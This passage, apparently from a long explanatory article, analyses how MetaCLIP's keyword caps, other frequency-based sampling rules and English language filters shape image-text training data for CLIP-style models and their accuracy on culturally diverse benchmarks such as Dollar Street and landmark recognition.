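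The cap also leaves the ratios among rare entries unchanged. If one people's name has 15,000 captions and another's has 150, selection raises both names' shares of the data fourfold, but the first still has a hundred times as many captions as the second.

These guaranteed pairs, included because their captions contain a word that few other captions contain, make up between a fifth and three quarters of MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs. The 16,000 head entries contribute about 20,000 pairs each, or 320 million at most, so at least 80 million pairs must have come in through a tail entry. The upper limit is the number of tail matches, roughly 250 to 300 million.

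The guarantee depends on the size of the pool. Xu and colleagues also built a pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs from Common Crawl pages going back to 2013. If matches for "queer" grew in proportion to the pool, there would be about 127,000 of them, and with the cap still at 20,000, each caption would have a 16% chance of being selected through that word. Slightly more pairs would be selected through the word than before, but they would make up a smaller share of the corpus, which had grown to a billion pairs.

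### Skew inside an entry

The cap changes how much of the corpus each entry supplies, regardless of what the entry's pictures show. Suppose "engineer" matches a million captions and 5% of the photographs show women. A random draw of 20,000 pairs would include about 1,000 photographs of women, rarely more than 60 above or below that, so the share would stay very close to 5%.

The reason is visible in the algebra. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Balance*, treat keyword capping as one step of a much older procedure for adjusting tables. Imagine a table with a row for each caption *x*, a column for each keyword *y*, and in each cell the share *R*(*x*,*y*) of the data that it holds. Let $R_Y(y)$ be the current total of column *y* and $P_Y(y)$ the total that the designer wants. The step replaces each cell by

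$$Q(x,y)=R(x,y)\,\frac{P_Y(y)}{R_Y(y)}$$

Rescaling multiplies every cell in a column by the same number, so the proportions within the column stay the same. If 5% of the "engineer" column was photographs of women, 5% of the rescaled column is too. Liu and colleagues prove that repeating such steps over both rows and columns makes estimates from the data less variable if the target totals are correct. This doesn't support using a cap to represent people fairly, because nobody claims that every word on the list is equally common in the world, and the totals are for words rather than people.

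For simplicity, Liu and colleagues give each caption a single keyword. MetaCLIP's captions have 3.5 matches on average, and the other matches can change women's 5% share considerably. Suppose one in ten of the men's captions also contains a rare listed surname, and none of the women's captions does. The program keeps all 95,000 of those men's pairs and 2% of the remaining 855,000, or 112,100 in total. It keeps 1,000 of the women's pairs. The share of women falls from 5% to 0.9%, and the corpus contains about 113,000 "engineer" pairs despite a cap of 20,000. If rare surnames were equally common in both groups' captions, the share would stay at 5%.

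A skew could also shrink in this way, though common words have little effect. Suppose every woman's caption contains "woman", because people tend to mention what they find unusual, and that this word has 10 million matches. It adds a 0.2% chance of selection to the 2% from "engineer", which raises the women's share from 5% to about 5.5%. Tail entries have the large effects, so it probably matters more which people have rare listed words in their captions than how any common word is capped. For names, that depends mostly on Wikipedia. Nobody seems to have published a count of such words by gender or region, although the captions of an open corpus would be enough to make one.

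Words with several meanings cause a related problem. The capitalised entry "Black" has 33 million matches, including captions about shoes, phones, Black Friday and the Black Sea as well as Black people. In web captions the word mostly describes clothing. If 1% of the matches concerned people, that would be 330,000 captions, but only about 200 of them would be among the 20,000 that the program draws for this entry. With their own entry, those captions would supply 20,000 pairs. A two-word entry such as "Black women" would separate captions about people from the rest, but pairs of very common words tend to score low on pointwise mutual information, the measure used to choose word pairs for the list.

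Case-sensitive matching separates some meanings, such as "Polish" from "polish" and "Turkey" from "turkey". But shops often capitalize every word in a caption, so "Red Nail Polish" counts towards the same entry as a caption about a Polish wedding. The more shop captions match a nationality's entry, the less likely a caption about the people is to be selected through that entry.

### Results with different caps and with none

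Matching and capping both raise a model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained their smallest type of model separately on three sets of 400 million English pairs. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 57.4% with pairs drawn at random from the web, 60.8% with pairs that matched the query list, and 65.5% with pairs that were both matched and capped.

They also varied the cap and trained one model on the whole matched pool with no cap. Each model processed 12.8 billion pairs during training. Country211 tests whether a model can name the country where a photograph was taken, and guessing would score about 0.5%.

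| Cap per entry | Average of 26 tests | ImageNet | Country211 | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 65.5% | 16.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 65.5% | 17.2% | 63.4% | 70.7% |
| 35,000 | 57.8% | 65.4% | 17.7% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| 20,000, redrawn during training | 58.5% | 66.1% | 17.6% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| None (1.6 billion pairs) | 56.6% | 61.9% | 15.1% | 50.8% | 77.0% |

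Having some cap matters much more than its exact size. Xu and colleagues call 20,000 the best setting, but it beats the neighbouring settings by less than one point on average and by at most 0.1 points on ImageNet. They report variation between training runs only for ImageNet (about 0.1 points), so the differences on Country211 between 16.1%, 17.2% and 17.7% could be noise. The gap between 17.2% with the cap and 15.1% without it is more persuasive, because all four capped models beat the uncapped one.

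Country211 is the only one of the 26 tests that directly covers places, and a two-point gain on it is weak evidence about people, because it could come from recognizing more landmarks. Xu and colleagues also measured how far the mix of entries in the training data was from an even mix of the test's country names, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical. The cap reduced the difference from 5.7 to 5.2 for country names and from 6.8 to 5.1 for ImageNet's categories. The cap removes pairs for country names that are common in captions and leaves the rest unchanged, but the mix remains far from even.

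A tighter cap helped the model tell bird species apart but hurt it on cars, where the uncapped model was best by five points or more. Hardly any of these birds and cars have their own entries, so the difference probably comes from the other words in the captions. Birdwatchers use words like "albatross" that are rare enough to keep a caption from being discarded. Car dealers use manufacturers' names, years and colours, which are all very common, so the cap discards most of their captions, along with the names of the car models in them. The cap would likewise discard many pictures of a people whose name is not on the list and whose photographs have captions about weddings, markets and children, so the uncapped model would be trained on more of them.

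Redrawing the sample during training is an easy improvement for such groups. Instead of choosing 20,000 "wedding" pairs once, the program keeps drawing from the full pool, so the model sees many different weddings while weddings remain the same share of its training data. The model trained this way had the best average result in the table. However, the developer must download and store all the images. Avoiding that was one attraction of Xu and colleagues' method, which can discard about 90% of English pairs before downloading any images.

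Xu and colleagues also asked people to rate 100 random pairs from the capped data and 100 from the uncapped data on a scale of 1 to 5. Capped pairs scored 4.41 for how well the text described the image and 4.67 for the quality of the text itself, compared with 3.72 and 4.06 for uncapped pairs. A closer match between image and text should help the model learn about whatever the image shows. The text rating is harder to interpret here because the guidelines included capitalisation, sentence structure and "recognized words" as measures of quality, and a caption in Nigerian Pidgin would lose marks on the last of these. The raters did not record which people or places the images showed.

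### Dollar Street scores for three corpora

The Dollar Street photographs of household objects are more relevant to underrepresented groups than ImageNet is. Xu and colleagues tested models of three sizes, trained separately on WebImageText, the open corpus LAION-400M and MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs.

| Model size | WebImageText | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32) | 53.9% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
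| Medium (ViT-B/16) | 58.8% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | 63.0% | 61.7% | 67.3% |

MetaCLIP scored highest at every model size, beating WebImageText by 1.8 to 5.8 points. It also led WebImageText on GeoDE, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. The large model gained 4.3 points on Dollar Street but only 0.7 on ImageNet, so a general improvement in the model doesn't seem to explain all of the Dollar Street gain.

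The cap probably doesn't explain the difference between MetaCLIP's and OpenAI's results, since OpenAI's WebImageText had one too. MetaCLIP's pages are up to two years newer than OpenAI's model, and they come from Common Crawl, which covers far more websites than the "handful" that OpenAI mentions. The cap is a more plausible explanation for the difference from LAION, whose makers used a CLIP model to filter pairs and had no cap per word. But LAION's pool was different as well, and its models used a different batch size and learning schedule. Xu and colleagues don't give a Dollar Street score for their own uncapped model, which would have isolated the cap's effect. They report one score per model with no breakdown by income, so readers can't calculate the gap between rich and poor homes.

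The ranking is different on Country211, where the large WebImageText model scored 31.9%, MetaCLIP 30.9% and LAION 23.0%. Both capped corpora are well ahead of the uncapped one, but MetaCLIP no longer leads WebImageText.

Xu and colleagues also sampled the larger pool with caps of 20,000 and 170,000 pairs per entry, giving corpora of 1 billion and 2.5 billion pairs. The tighter cap adds new pictures only for entries that had been below it, while the looser one adds them for common words as well. With the large model, bird accuracy rose from 75.9% on the original 400 million pairs to 83.1% with the tight cap and 80.1% with the loose one. Flowers followed the same pattern. Country211 accuracy rose from 30.9% to 32.2% with the tight cap and 34.0% with the loose one. On Dollar Street, the large model did best with the tight cap (69.4% against 67.4%), but the small and medium models did best with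 the loose one. New pictures for rare words help with things that have rare names. Household objects mostly have common names, such as "stove" and "bed", and what distinguishes a poor family's stove is in the picture, so a cap on words cannot select for it.

### Other rules based on frequency

Researchers were already adjusting training data by word frequency when OpenAI built CLIP. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) describes models trained at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs. It compares natural sampling, which leaves each hashtag as common as it is on Instagram, with two alternatives. Uniform sampling picks a hashtag at random, with equal probability, and then an image that carries it. Square-root sampling reduces the frequencies of common hashtags to their square roots. Each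 alternative improved accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 6% over natural sampling, in tests with 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 categories.

The rules treat rare words quite differently. Here are the relative amounts of training data that three words would get, with the rarest word's amount set to 1.

| Rule | Word with 100 images | Word with 10,000 | Word with 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
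| Plain square root | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cap of 20,000 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cap limits the number of pairs for common entries and leaves rare entries unchanged. Square-root sampling also narrows the gap between rare and very rare entries, but it can do this only by repeating images. Under uniform sampling, the model draws from a hashtag with 100 images as often as from one with a million, so it sees each of the 100 images far more often.

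In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) applied a square-root rule to about 3.6 billion Instagram images, then repeated every image that had a hashtag with fewer than 5,000 images about a hundred times. These rare-hashtag images ended up as 30% of the training examples. The photographs came from almost all countries, but the vocabulary included only hashtags that users in the United States had used more than once and that corresponded to a WordNet entry. A hashtag common in Jakarta but unknown to Americans was not in the vocabulary, so the repetition did not apply to it.

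The resulting model still showed large differences in accuracy between countries on Dollar Street. Singh and colleagues then tested it on a private set of millions of images from 15 countries, which they describe as more carefully collected, and accuracy varied less, from 65% to 70%. They attribute the weaker results in non-English-speaking countries to the English hashtags used in training. The private set may well be the better measure for people who post on Instagram, but it is a weaker measure for the homes in Dollar Street that had no internet connection. Singh and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the hundredfold repetition, so the effect of that repetition on the differences between countries is unknown.

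Google took nearly the opposite approach to rare words in ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built the training data. They wanted to keep the natural distribution of web captions and do only light cleaning. They listed the 100 million most frequent single words and two-word sequences in their raw data, and discarded any caption with a "rare token" outside that list. They also discarded captions shared by more than ten images, and captions shorter than 3 words or longer than 20. This left 1.8 billion English image-text pairs.

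MetaCLIP keeps any caption that contains a rare word from its list, whereas ALIGN removes any caption that contains a sufficiently rare word. How many names ALIGN's rule affects depends on whether every pair of neighbouring words must also be on its list of 100 million items, which Jia and colleagues do not specify. A list that long has room for almost any word that people use, and their example of a removed caption is a jumble of computer codes. But if pairs must be listed too, an obscure person's first name and surname could be enough to exclude a photograph.

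ALIGN's length rule removes a portrait captioned with only a first name and a surname, however famous the sitter is, because the caption has just two words. It would also remove "Hamar girl" but could keep "Hamar girl smiling". The repetition rule removes captions shared by many images, and Jia and colleagues give "cristina" as an example of one that is often irrelevant to the image. That is fair when training a model to recognise objects, but someone called Cristina might write the same caption under her own picture. Both rules apply to everyone alike. They probably do most harm where captions are short, but nobody has compared caption length across groups.

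ALIGN used no query list or cap and reached 76.4% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for the best CLIP model, but it had more than four times as many pairs and a different image encoder. A developer with enough data can evidently get good average accuracy without a cap. On fairness, Jia and colleagues warn only that someone should check whether the mix of people, clothing, food and art in the data skews the model's performance, and that the data may need balancing.

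Another method scores captions by all their words and needs no list. Liang and Larson (2024), who developed it to speed up training, give each word *w* that makes up a fraction *f*(*w*) of all the words in the data a discard value

$$P(w)=1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f(w)}}\ \text{ if } f(w)>t,\qquad P(w)=1\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *t* is one in ten million. A caption of *n* words has the score $S=\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\prod_i P(w_i)\right)$, and the method keeps the captions with the highest scores. "A picture of barcode" scores 0.045 and "a picture of dog" scores 0.0075, because "barcode" is less common than "dog".

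The second half of the rule penalizes the rarest names. A word at or below the threshold has a discard value of 1, the same as an extremely common word. "A picture of" followed by such a name scores 0.0045, lower than the dog caption, so the method would prune it first. If the name were twice as frequent as the threshold, the caption would score 0.18 and almost certainly be kept. Liang and Larson used 9.3 million captions of at most 32 words, which puts the threshold at about 30 occurrences or fewer. They argue that such words are too few to affect the model's performance much, which is probably true of its average performance.

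Liang and Larson's model scored 34.8% on ImageNet when trained on all 9.3 million pairs. Training on the best-scoring half gave 29.8%, compared with 28.2% for a random half. With 80% of the data and one extra pass through all of it at the end, the model reached 35.0%, so pruning saved about a sixth of the training without losing accuracy. The extra pass is partly meant to cover concepts that pruning had removed. The model sees each discarded caption once and the others 31 times. Liang and Larson compare their method with MetaCLIP's only by argument, and they did not test either method on groups of people.

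All these rules read the caption. Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, count what is in the picture instead. They ran an image-tagging model and then an object detector over 128 million web images, which gave each image a list of objects from a vocabulary of 12,253. During training, their program draws 20,480 pairs at random and chooses 4,096 of them for the model to learn from. It gives each candidate image a score, averaged over the objects *c* in it:

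$$h=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

In this formula, *C* is the set of objects in the image, $n_c$ is the number of chosen images that already contain object *c*, $t_c$ is the target number, and $F_c$ is how often the object occurs among the 20,480. An object that has reached its target adds nothing to the score. At the start, an image whose only object occurs once scores 2, and one whose only object occurs 500 times scores 1.002. The program selects the highest-scoring image, updates the counts and repeats.

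Ghosh and colleagues compared their method with random sampling and with a MetaCLIP-style cap of 70,000 images per object, applied once before training. On ImageNet, a small CLIP model scored 17.3% with random sampling, 18.2% with the fixed cap and 21.9% with their method. On a test of objects that are rare in web data, the scores were 5.1%, 5.3% and 7.5%. Averaged over all their classification tests, the fixed cap did worse than random sampling for this model (26.9% against 28.2%), though it did better for a SigLIP model. The fixed cap left only 25.6 million images, which the model saw five times each, so discarding four fifths of a fairly small pool may explain part of its poor result.

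Counting the objects in pictures solves the problem of uninformative captions such as "our home, 2014". It would also find the women among the engineers if the vocabulary included them, but Ghosh and colleagues define a concept as an object that can be located in an image, and they take their vocabulary from object-recognition datasets. The tags also depend on the tagging model, which could miss a clay hearth or call it something else. Unlike MetaCLIP's cap, the target that Ghosh and colleagues set for each object is a true limit on appearances. Once enough chosen images contain an object, the program rules out every remaining image that has it. If "person" reaches its target early, photographs of people wearing or holding something unusual could be excluded. The bonus for rare objects works against this by putting such pictures near the front of the queue, provided that the tagging model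 has recognised the unusual object.

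## English-only selection and lists for other languages

The query list and cap described so far apply to English captions. Before matching captions to the list, Xu and colleagues ran a language filter, a program that predicts which language a text is in, and kept only the pairs whose captions it classified as English. Because the filter discards each rejected caption's image too, it also affects which pictures a model is trained on. A model needs Swahili text to learn Swahili words, but it can learn what a Tanzanian kitchen looks like from pictures captioned in any language.

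### What the list and the filter discard

Roughly a third of captioned images on the web have English text. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues found this share in a nearly raw sample of 128 million pairs from Common Crawl (*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, 2024). Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found English on 35.4% of the pages in a Google collection of 100 billion pairs (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025). Meta (2025) puts the English share a little higher, estimating in a plain-language account of MetaCLIP 2 that the English filter threw away 60% of the web.

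Suppose that 35 of every 100 captions are in English. The language filter removes the other 65. Matching against MetaCLIP's list then leaves 17 or 18, and the cap leaves about four. The language filter therefore removes most of the discarded captions.

An English word list without a language filter would let some non-English captions through. The entry "in" is also a word in German, Dutch and Italian. Place names often match, so a Spanish caption about a wedding in Oaxaca could be selected if "Oaxaca" is on the list. OpenAI described an English list for WebImageText but no separate language filter, so its corpus probably contains some non-English captions that matched only a name or a shared word.

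Language filters also make mistakes, especially on short texts. Nguyen and colleagues print an unselected sample of captions with the language that their software detected. The software labelled "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese, a Chinese caption about a school camp on New Zealand's Waiheke Island as German, and a Romanian advertisement for a bed as Catalan. Other software will make different mistakes, but a caption containing only a person's name gives any program little evidence of the language. An English-only filter could discard an English-speaking Nigerian family's portrait because the sitter has a Yoruba name.

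Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images with English captions differ from images with non-English captions. They trained a classifier on 100,000 images of each kind, then tested it on new images without any text. It was right 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The two sets of images therefore differ, but they overlap heavily, partly because the same product photographs appear on sites in many languages.

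### Google DeepMind's "No Filter" experiment

Pouget and colleagues measured how filtering training data for English captions affects a model. They made three versions of the training data from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images with text. The first contained only pairs with English captions. The second contained pairs in all languages, with minimal filtering. The third was the same as the second, except that Google Translate had translated every non-English caption into English. They trained three SigLIP models of the same size on 10 billion pairs from each version, using a different random seed to set each model's starting values.

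The tests included a version of GLDv2 with 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. COCO tests whether a model can find the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption.

| Test | English only | Multilingual | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
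| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, photograph to caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, caption to photograph | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

Every difference between the English and translated columns is too large to be explained by variation between seeds. The English-only model confused foreign landmarks with similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower with Toronto's CN Tower. It did better on ImageNet and COCO, whose photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, so a developer who looked only at those two tests would keep the filter.

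The multilingual model has a negligible advantage over the English-only one on Dollar Street and GeoDE. All the tests use English labels, and a model trained on captions in many languages learns from fewer examples that connect English words with pictures. Translating the captions into English removes that disadvantage without changing the images. On landmarks, the broader data added 2.3 points, and translating the captions added another 3.3.

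Average accuracy does not show most of the effect on poor households. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with monthly incomes up to $200 and 62.4% in homes above about $2,000, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated data the gap was 27.4 points, about five sixths as large. Accuracy rose on photographs from Africa and South America and fell on those from Europe and North America, so the gap probably narrowed both because accuracy improved for poorer homes and because it declined for richer ones.

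Pouget and colleagues also designed a test that leaves out the text encoder. They kept the image encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on up to 25 photographs from each country, and tested how well it predicted where new photographs were taken. On GeoDE, accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only encoder, 37.1% with the multilingual one and 36.5% with the translated one. On Dollar Street, it was 24.4%, 30.1% and 29.2%. Since translation makes almost no difference here, the gain must come from the additional pairs rather than the captions' language. This is the best evidence that a language filter removes visual knowledge. However, an encoder might capture enough about wall sockets or food packaging to place a photograph and still fail to recognise the stove in it, so higher scores don't directly show better recognition.

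A test set in many languages may not cover many cultures. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 photographs from 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues tested their models on its English captions and on English translations of the others, and found no significant differences between the three models. They think tourists took many of the photographs. Twelve of the hundred pictures from the Arab world show cars.

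The gains also varied by language. On MaRVL, a set of pictures that native speakers chose to represent concepts in their own cultures, the translated data helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese pictures but not the Tamil and Swahili ones.

### Ending the training in English

Pouget and colleagues then tried to recover the lost ImageNet accuracy by training on the translated global data and finishing on English pairs. When the last sixth of training used English pairs, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, 2.1 points better than the English-only model but 3.6 points worse than the model trained only on global data. Other splits kept 0.5 to 1.5 points of the landmark gain. Two points on the landmark test are about 30 photographs, so the advantage that remains after English fine-tuning is small and not very certain.

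Mixing English and global data from the start worked better. A model trained on five parts English data to one part global data scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks, while one trained on equal parts scored 69.7% and 48.3%. But mixing requires training a new model, which takes more than 12 times as much computation as a short period of fine-tuning.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that global data should come first, because fine-tuning an English model on global data does not close the gap. Their landmark scores support this only when the fine-tuning is short. A model trained on English data for two thirds of its training and global data for the final third scored 49.2% on landmarks and 68.4% on ImageNet, about the same as the 49.5% and 68.2% of a model trained on global data throughout. Data seen late in training seems to matter more than data seen early.

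### Translated captions

If English labels handicap multilingual data, a developer can translate the captions into English before selecting pairs. Nguyen and colleagues did this for all 128 million pairs in DataComp's pool, using No Language Left Behind, an open translation model that covers 200 languages. They then kept the pairs whose image and text matched best according to a trained model, tried several cut-offs for each kind of caption, and trained small CLIP models on the selected pairs. The table shows results for the best setting for each kind of caption. The GeoDE column shows accuracy in the region where the model did worst.

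| Captions used for training | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Originals in all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| All captions translated | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Originals plus translations | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Here the English-only model did worst even on ImageNet, the opposite of Google DeepMind's result. The likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues had only about 40 million English pairs to choose from, which left them short of good ones, while Google had billions. A developer with little data therefore has a reason to drop the language filter even if it cares only about its own model's accuracy.

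Much of the gain came from selecting different images. Non-English pairs made up 42% of the selection when the scoring model read the original captions and 57% when it read translations. Translating the captions of pairs already selected lowered worst-region accuracy on GeoDE from 68.8% to 66.8%.

With 30% of the pool selected each time, translation raised GeoDE accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest gain of any region. Nguyen and colleagues did not expect this, since captions in African languages are a tiny part of the data. They did not trace where the added images came from, but French, Portuguese and Arabic captions may have brought in pictures from Africa.

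Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the translated captions with captions that a model wrote from the images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy on the worst-performing GeoDE region fell from 70.9% to 69.6%. This suggests that diverse images help less without the captions people wrote for them. They call the test exploratory because the captioning model had seen few non-English examples and may have described unfamiliar scenes badly.

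Translation is worst for the languages where it would be most useful. Nguyen and colleagues measured its quality by translating captions into English and back, then scoring how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 being identical. The average score was 0.63. Bengali scored 0.88, Irish 0.24, Chechen 0.06 and Karachay-Balkar, a language of the North Caucasus, 0.003. Some of the lowest scores may be due to the software misidentifying the language of the captions.

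Translating English captions into other languages also has a drawback. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) recommends training on captions by native speakers where possible, because these captions differ from translations in what they describe and how they describe it, and also sound more natural.

*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) tested a model that had learned its other languages from machine translations of English captions. The model was used to find Dollar Street pictures of a given object, with queries in English and in a widely spoken language of the country where the pictures were taken. For pictures from poorer homes, the translated query did worse than the English one in 35 of 39 countries. Adding the country's name to the English query, as in "cutlery from Cameroon", did better than plain English in 38 of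 42 countries. The model had learned something about how these homes look, but queries in the local language were a poor way to draw on it. The match between country and language was rough, though, since the queries for Cameroon and Burkina Faso were in French.

### MetaCLIP 2's list and cap for each language

In MetaCLIP 2, Chuang and colleagues gave each language its own query list instead of using translation. They built the lists from the same kinds of source as OpenAI's: Wikipedias in 329 languages and WordNets in 31. For Chinese, Thai and other languages written without spaces, they used software to split Wikipedia's text into words. They identified each caption's language with a program and compared the caption only with that language's list. Otherwise the German word "mit", which means "with", would match the same entry as the abbreviation for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

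The cap also has to vary, because a number that is low for English would never be reached in a small language. Chuang and colleagues start with the English cap, $t_{en}$, and calculate what share *p* of all English matches comes from tail entries. With $n_e$ again standing for the number of captions that match entry *e*,

$$p=\frac{\sum_{e:\,n_e<t_{en}}n_e}{\sum_{e}n_e}$$

For English, *p* is about 6%. For every other language, the program sorts the entries from rarest to most common and adds up their matches until the total is as close as possible to 6% of all matches. The match count of the entry where it stops becomes that language's cap.

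In a hypothetical example, a large language has a million matches and a small one has a thousand. Each language's list has five entries, and each caption matches exactly one entry.

| Entry | Large language: matches | Kept, cap 30,000 | Small language: matches | Kept, cap 30 | Kept, cap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clay oven | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| kite | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
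| bridge | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| wedding | 240,000 | 30,000 | 240 | 30 | 240 |
| car | 700,000 | 30,000 | 700 | 30 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 |

In both languages the three rarest entries supply 6% of matches, so the cap is 30,000 for the large language and 30 for the small one. With a cap of 30,000, the small language would keep all its captions, and 70% of them would be about cars. Its own cap of 30 reduces that share to 25%.

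The small language loses 880 of its 1,000 captions. The large language loses the same proportion but still has 30,000 pictures of weddings, while the small one has 30. The rule balances words within each language but not the languages themselves. If their captions are distributed in the same way, each language's share of the corpus will equal its share of the pool.

### What MetaCLIP 2 gained and lost

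Chuang and colleagues tested the steps one at a time with a small model trained on 12.8 billion pairs. Babel-ImageNet is ImageNet with its labels translated into 280 languages. CVQA has multiple-choice questions about pictures from many cultures, asked here in the local language.

| Lists and captions | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | CVQA, local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English list, English captions | 67.5% | – | – |
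| English list, captions in all languages | 66.9% | – | – |
| One merged list, all captions | 62.1% | 31.2% | 45.8% |
| Separate lists, English cap for all | 61.1% | 31.5% | 46.5% |
| Separate lists, a cap per language | 64.7% | 31.5% | 46.6% |

The per-language cap raised English accuracy by 3.6 points and barely changed the scores in other languages. Chuang and colleagues explain that a cap set for English lets common words greatly outnumber rare ones in other languages. Lower caps probably also help English by shrinking the other languages' part of the corpus, which leaves more of a fixed training run for English. An average over 280 languages could hide gains or losses in the smallest.

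The small model still scored 2.8 points lower on ImageNet than with English-only training. Chuang and colleagues then trained larger models for longer, raising the number of pairs seen from 13 billion to 29 billion so that English pairs appeared as often as before. The large model (ViT-L/14, the biggest type OpenAI released) still scored lower than with English-only training, at 78.8% against 79.5%. Only the next size up, ViT-H/14, scored higher than its English-only counterpart.

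| Training data for ViT-H/14 | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GLDv2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% |
| All languages except English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 35.7% | 68.6% | 91.7% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that a big enough model benefits from both English and non-English data. The improvement on ImageNet from 80.4% to 81.3% is weak evidence for this, because the worldwide model was also trained on more than twice as many pairs, and they report no English-only model trained on 29 billion pairs. When both were trained on 13 billion, the English-only model scored 0.9 points higher. Developers who need a small, cheap model therefore still have a reason to keep the English filter.

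The landmark result is much stronger. With equal training, worldwide data raised accuracy by 13 points. The model that saw no English captions beat the English-only model by 16 points, although the test uses English names. People who live near a temple or bridge presumably photograph it and name it in their own language far more often than visitors do in English.

With equal training, worldwide data left the score on Dollar Street's household objects almost unchanged at 37.2%. Untranslated data had a similarly small effect in Google DeepMind's experiment, though the scores themselves are not comparable between the two projects. Removing a language filter adds pictures from people who post online in other languages, but none from homes without internet access, such as some of those in Dollar Street. Chuang and colleagues give no breakdown by income, so the average could hide a shift in favour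 of poorer homes.

### Languages with a small Wikipedia

A separate list helps a language only if its Wikipedia contains enough text. Chuang and colleagues do not state how often a word must appear to be listed in languages other than English. If they used OpenAI's minimum of 100 occurrences for every language, those with small Wikipedias would have very short lists.

Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how long each language's list would be. In most texts, the *r*-th most common word makes up about 0.1/*r* of all words, so it occurs about 0.1*N*/*r* times in a Wikipedia of *N* words. If a word must occur at least 100 times to be listed, the list has about *N*/1,000 entries. That is about 10,000 entries for a Wikipedia of 10 million words, 1,000 for one of a million words, and 100 for one of 100,000 words. The 100 most common words in any language are nearly all words like "of", "and" and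 "is". Captions would still match them, but applying the cap would keep captions almost at random, because the list would not separate captions about kites from captions about clay ovens.

Grammar makes this worse for some languages. Turkish, Swahili and Telugu use one word for what takes several words in English. For example, Turkish "evlerimizde" means "in our houses". Each form of a word counts separately, as variant spellings do in English, so even a frequently used noun can fall below the frequency floor.

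A lower frequency threshold would admit more words, but also more typing errors and foreign words. Article titles are a better source, since even a small Wikipedia has articles on its own region's towns. Most small languages have no WordNet to draw on, because there are only 31 WordNets for 329 Wikipedias.

Programs, or people who do not speak the language well, may write some of the articles in a small Wikipedia. A program called Lsjbot produced most of the millions of articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, many of them short entries on places and species. Selecting words by frequency there would favor the program's stock phrases and the names of obscure species over words that Cebuano speakers use for food, clothes and festivals. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large share of the Scots Wikipedia, so invented spellings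 could meet the minimum count while real ones fell short. Captions from web pages would be a better check on such a list than Wikipedia, though a very small language may have too few of them.

In practice, some languages also have no list of their own. The language identifier that Chuang and colleagues used does not cover the same languages as Wikipedia, so they combined the lists of languages that it does not tell apart and pooled those that it cannot identify as "other". Languages in a pooled group share one cap, which depends mostly on the largest language. A caption in an unrecognised language may also be labelled as a larger related language and compared with the wrong words.

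### Training on 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried collecting more data without a query list, a cap or a language filter. They gathered 100 billion pairs, removing only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so a model trained on the smallest subset went through it 100 times. The scores below are for their largest model. In the last two rows, a simple classifier guessed a photograph's country after seeing ten photographs from each country.

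| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street (objects) | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
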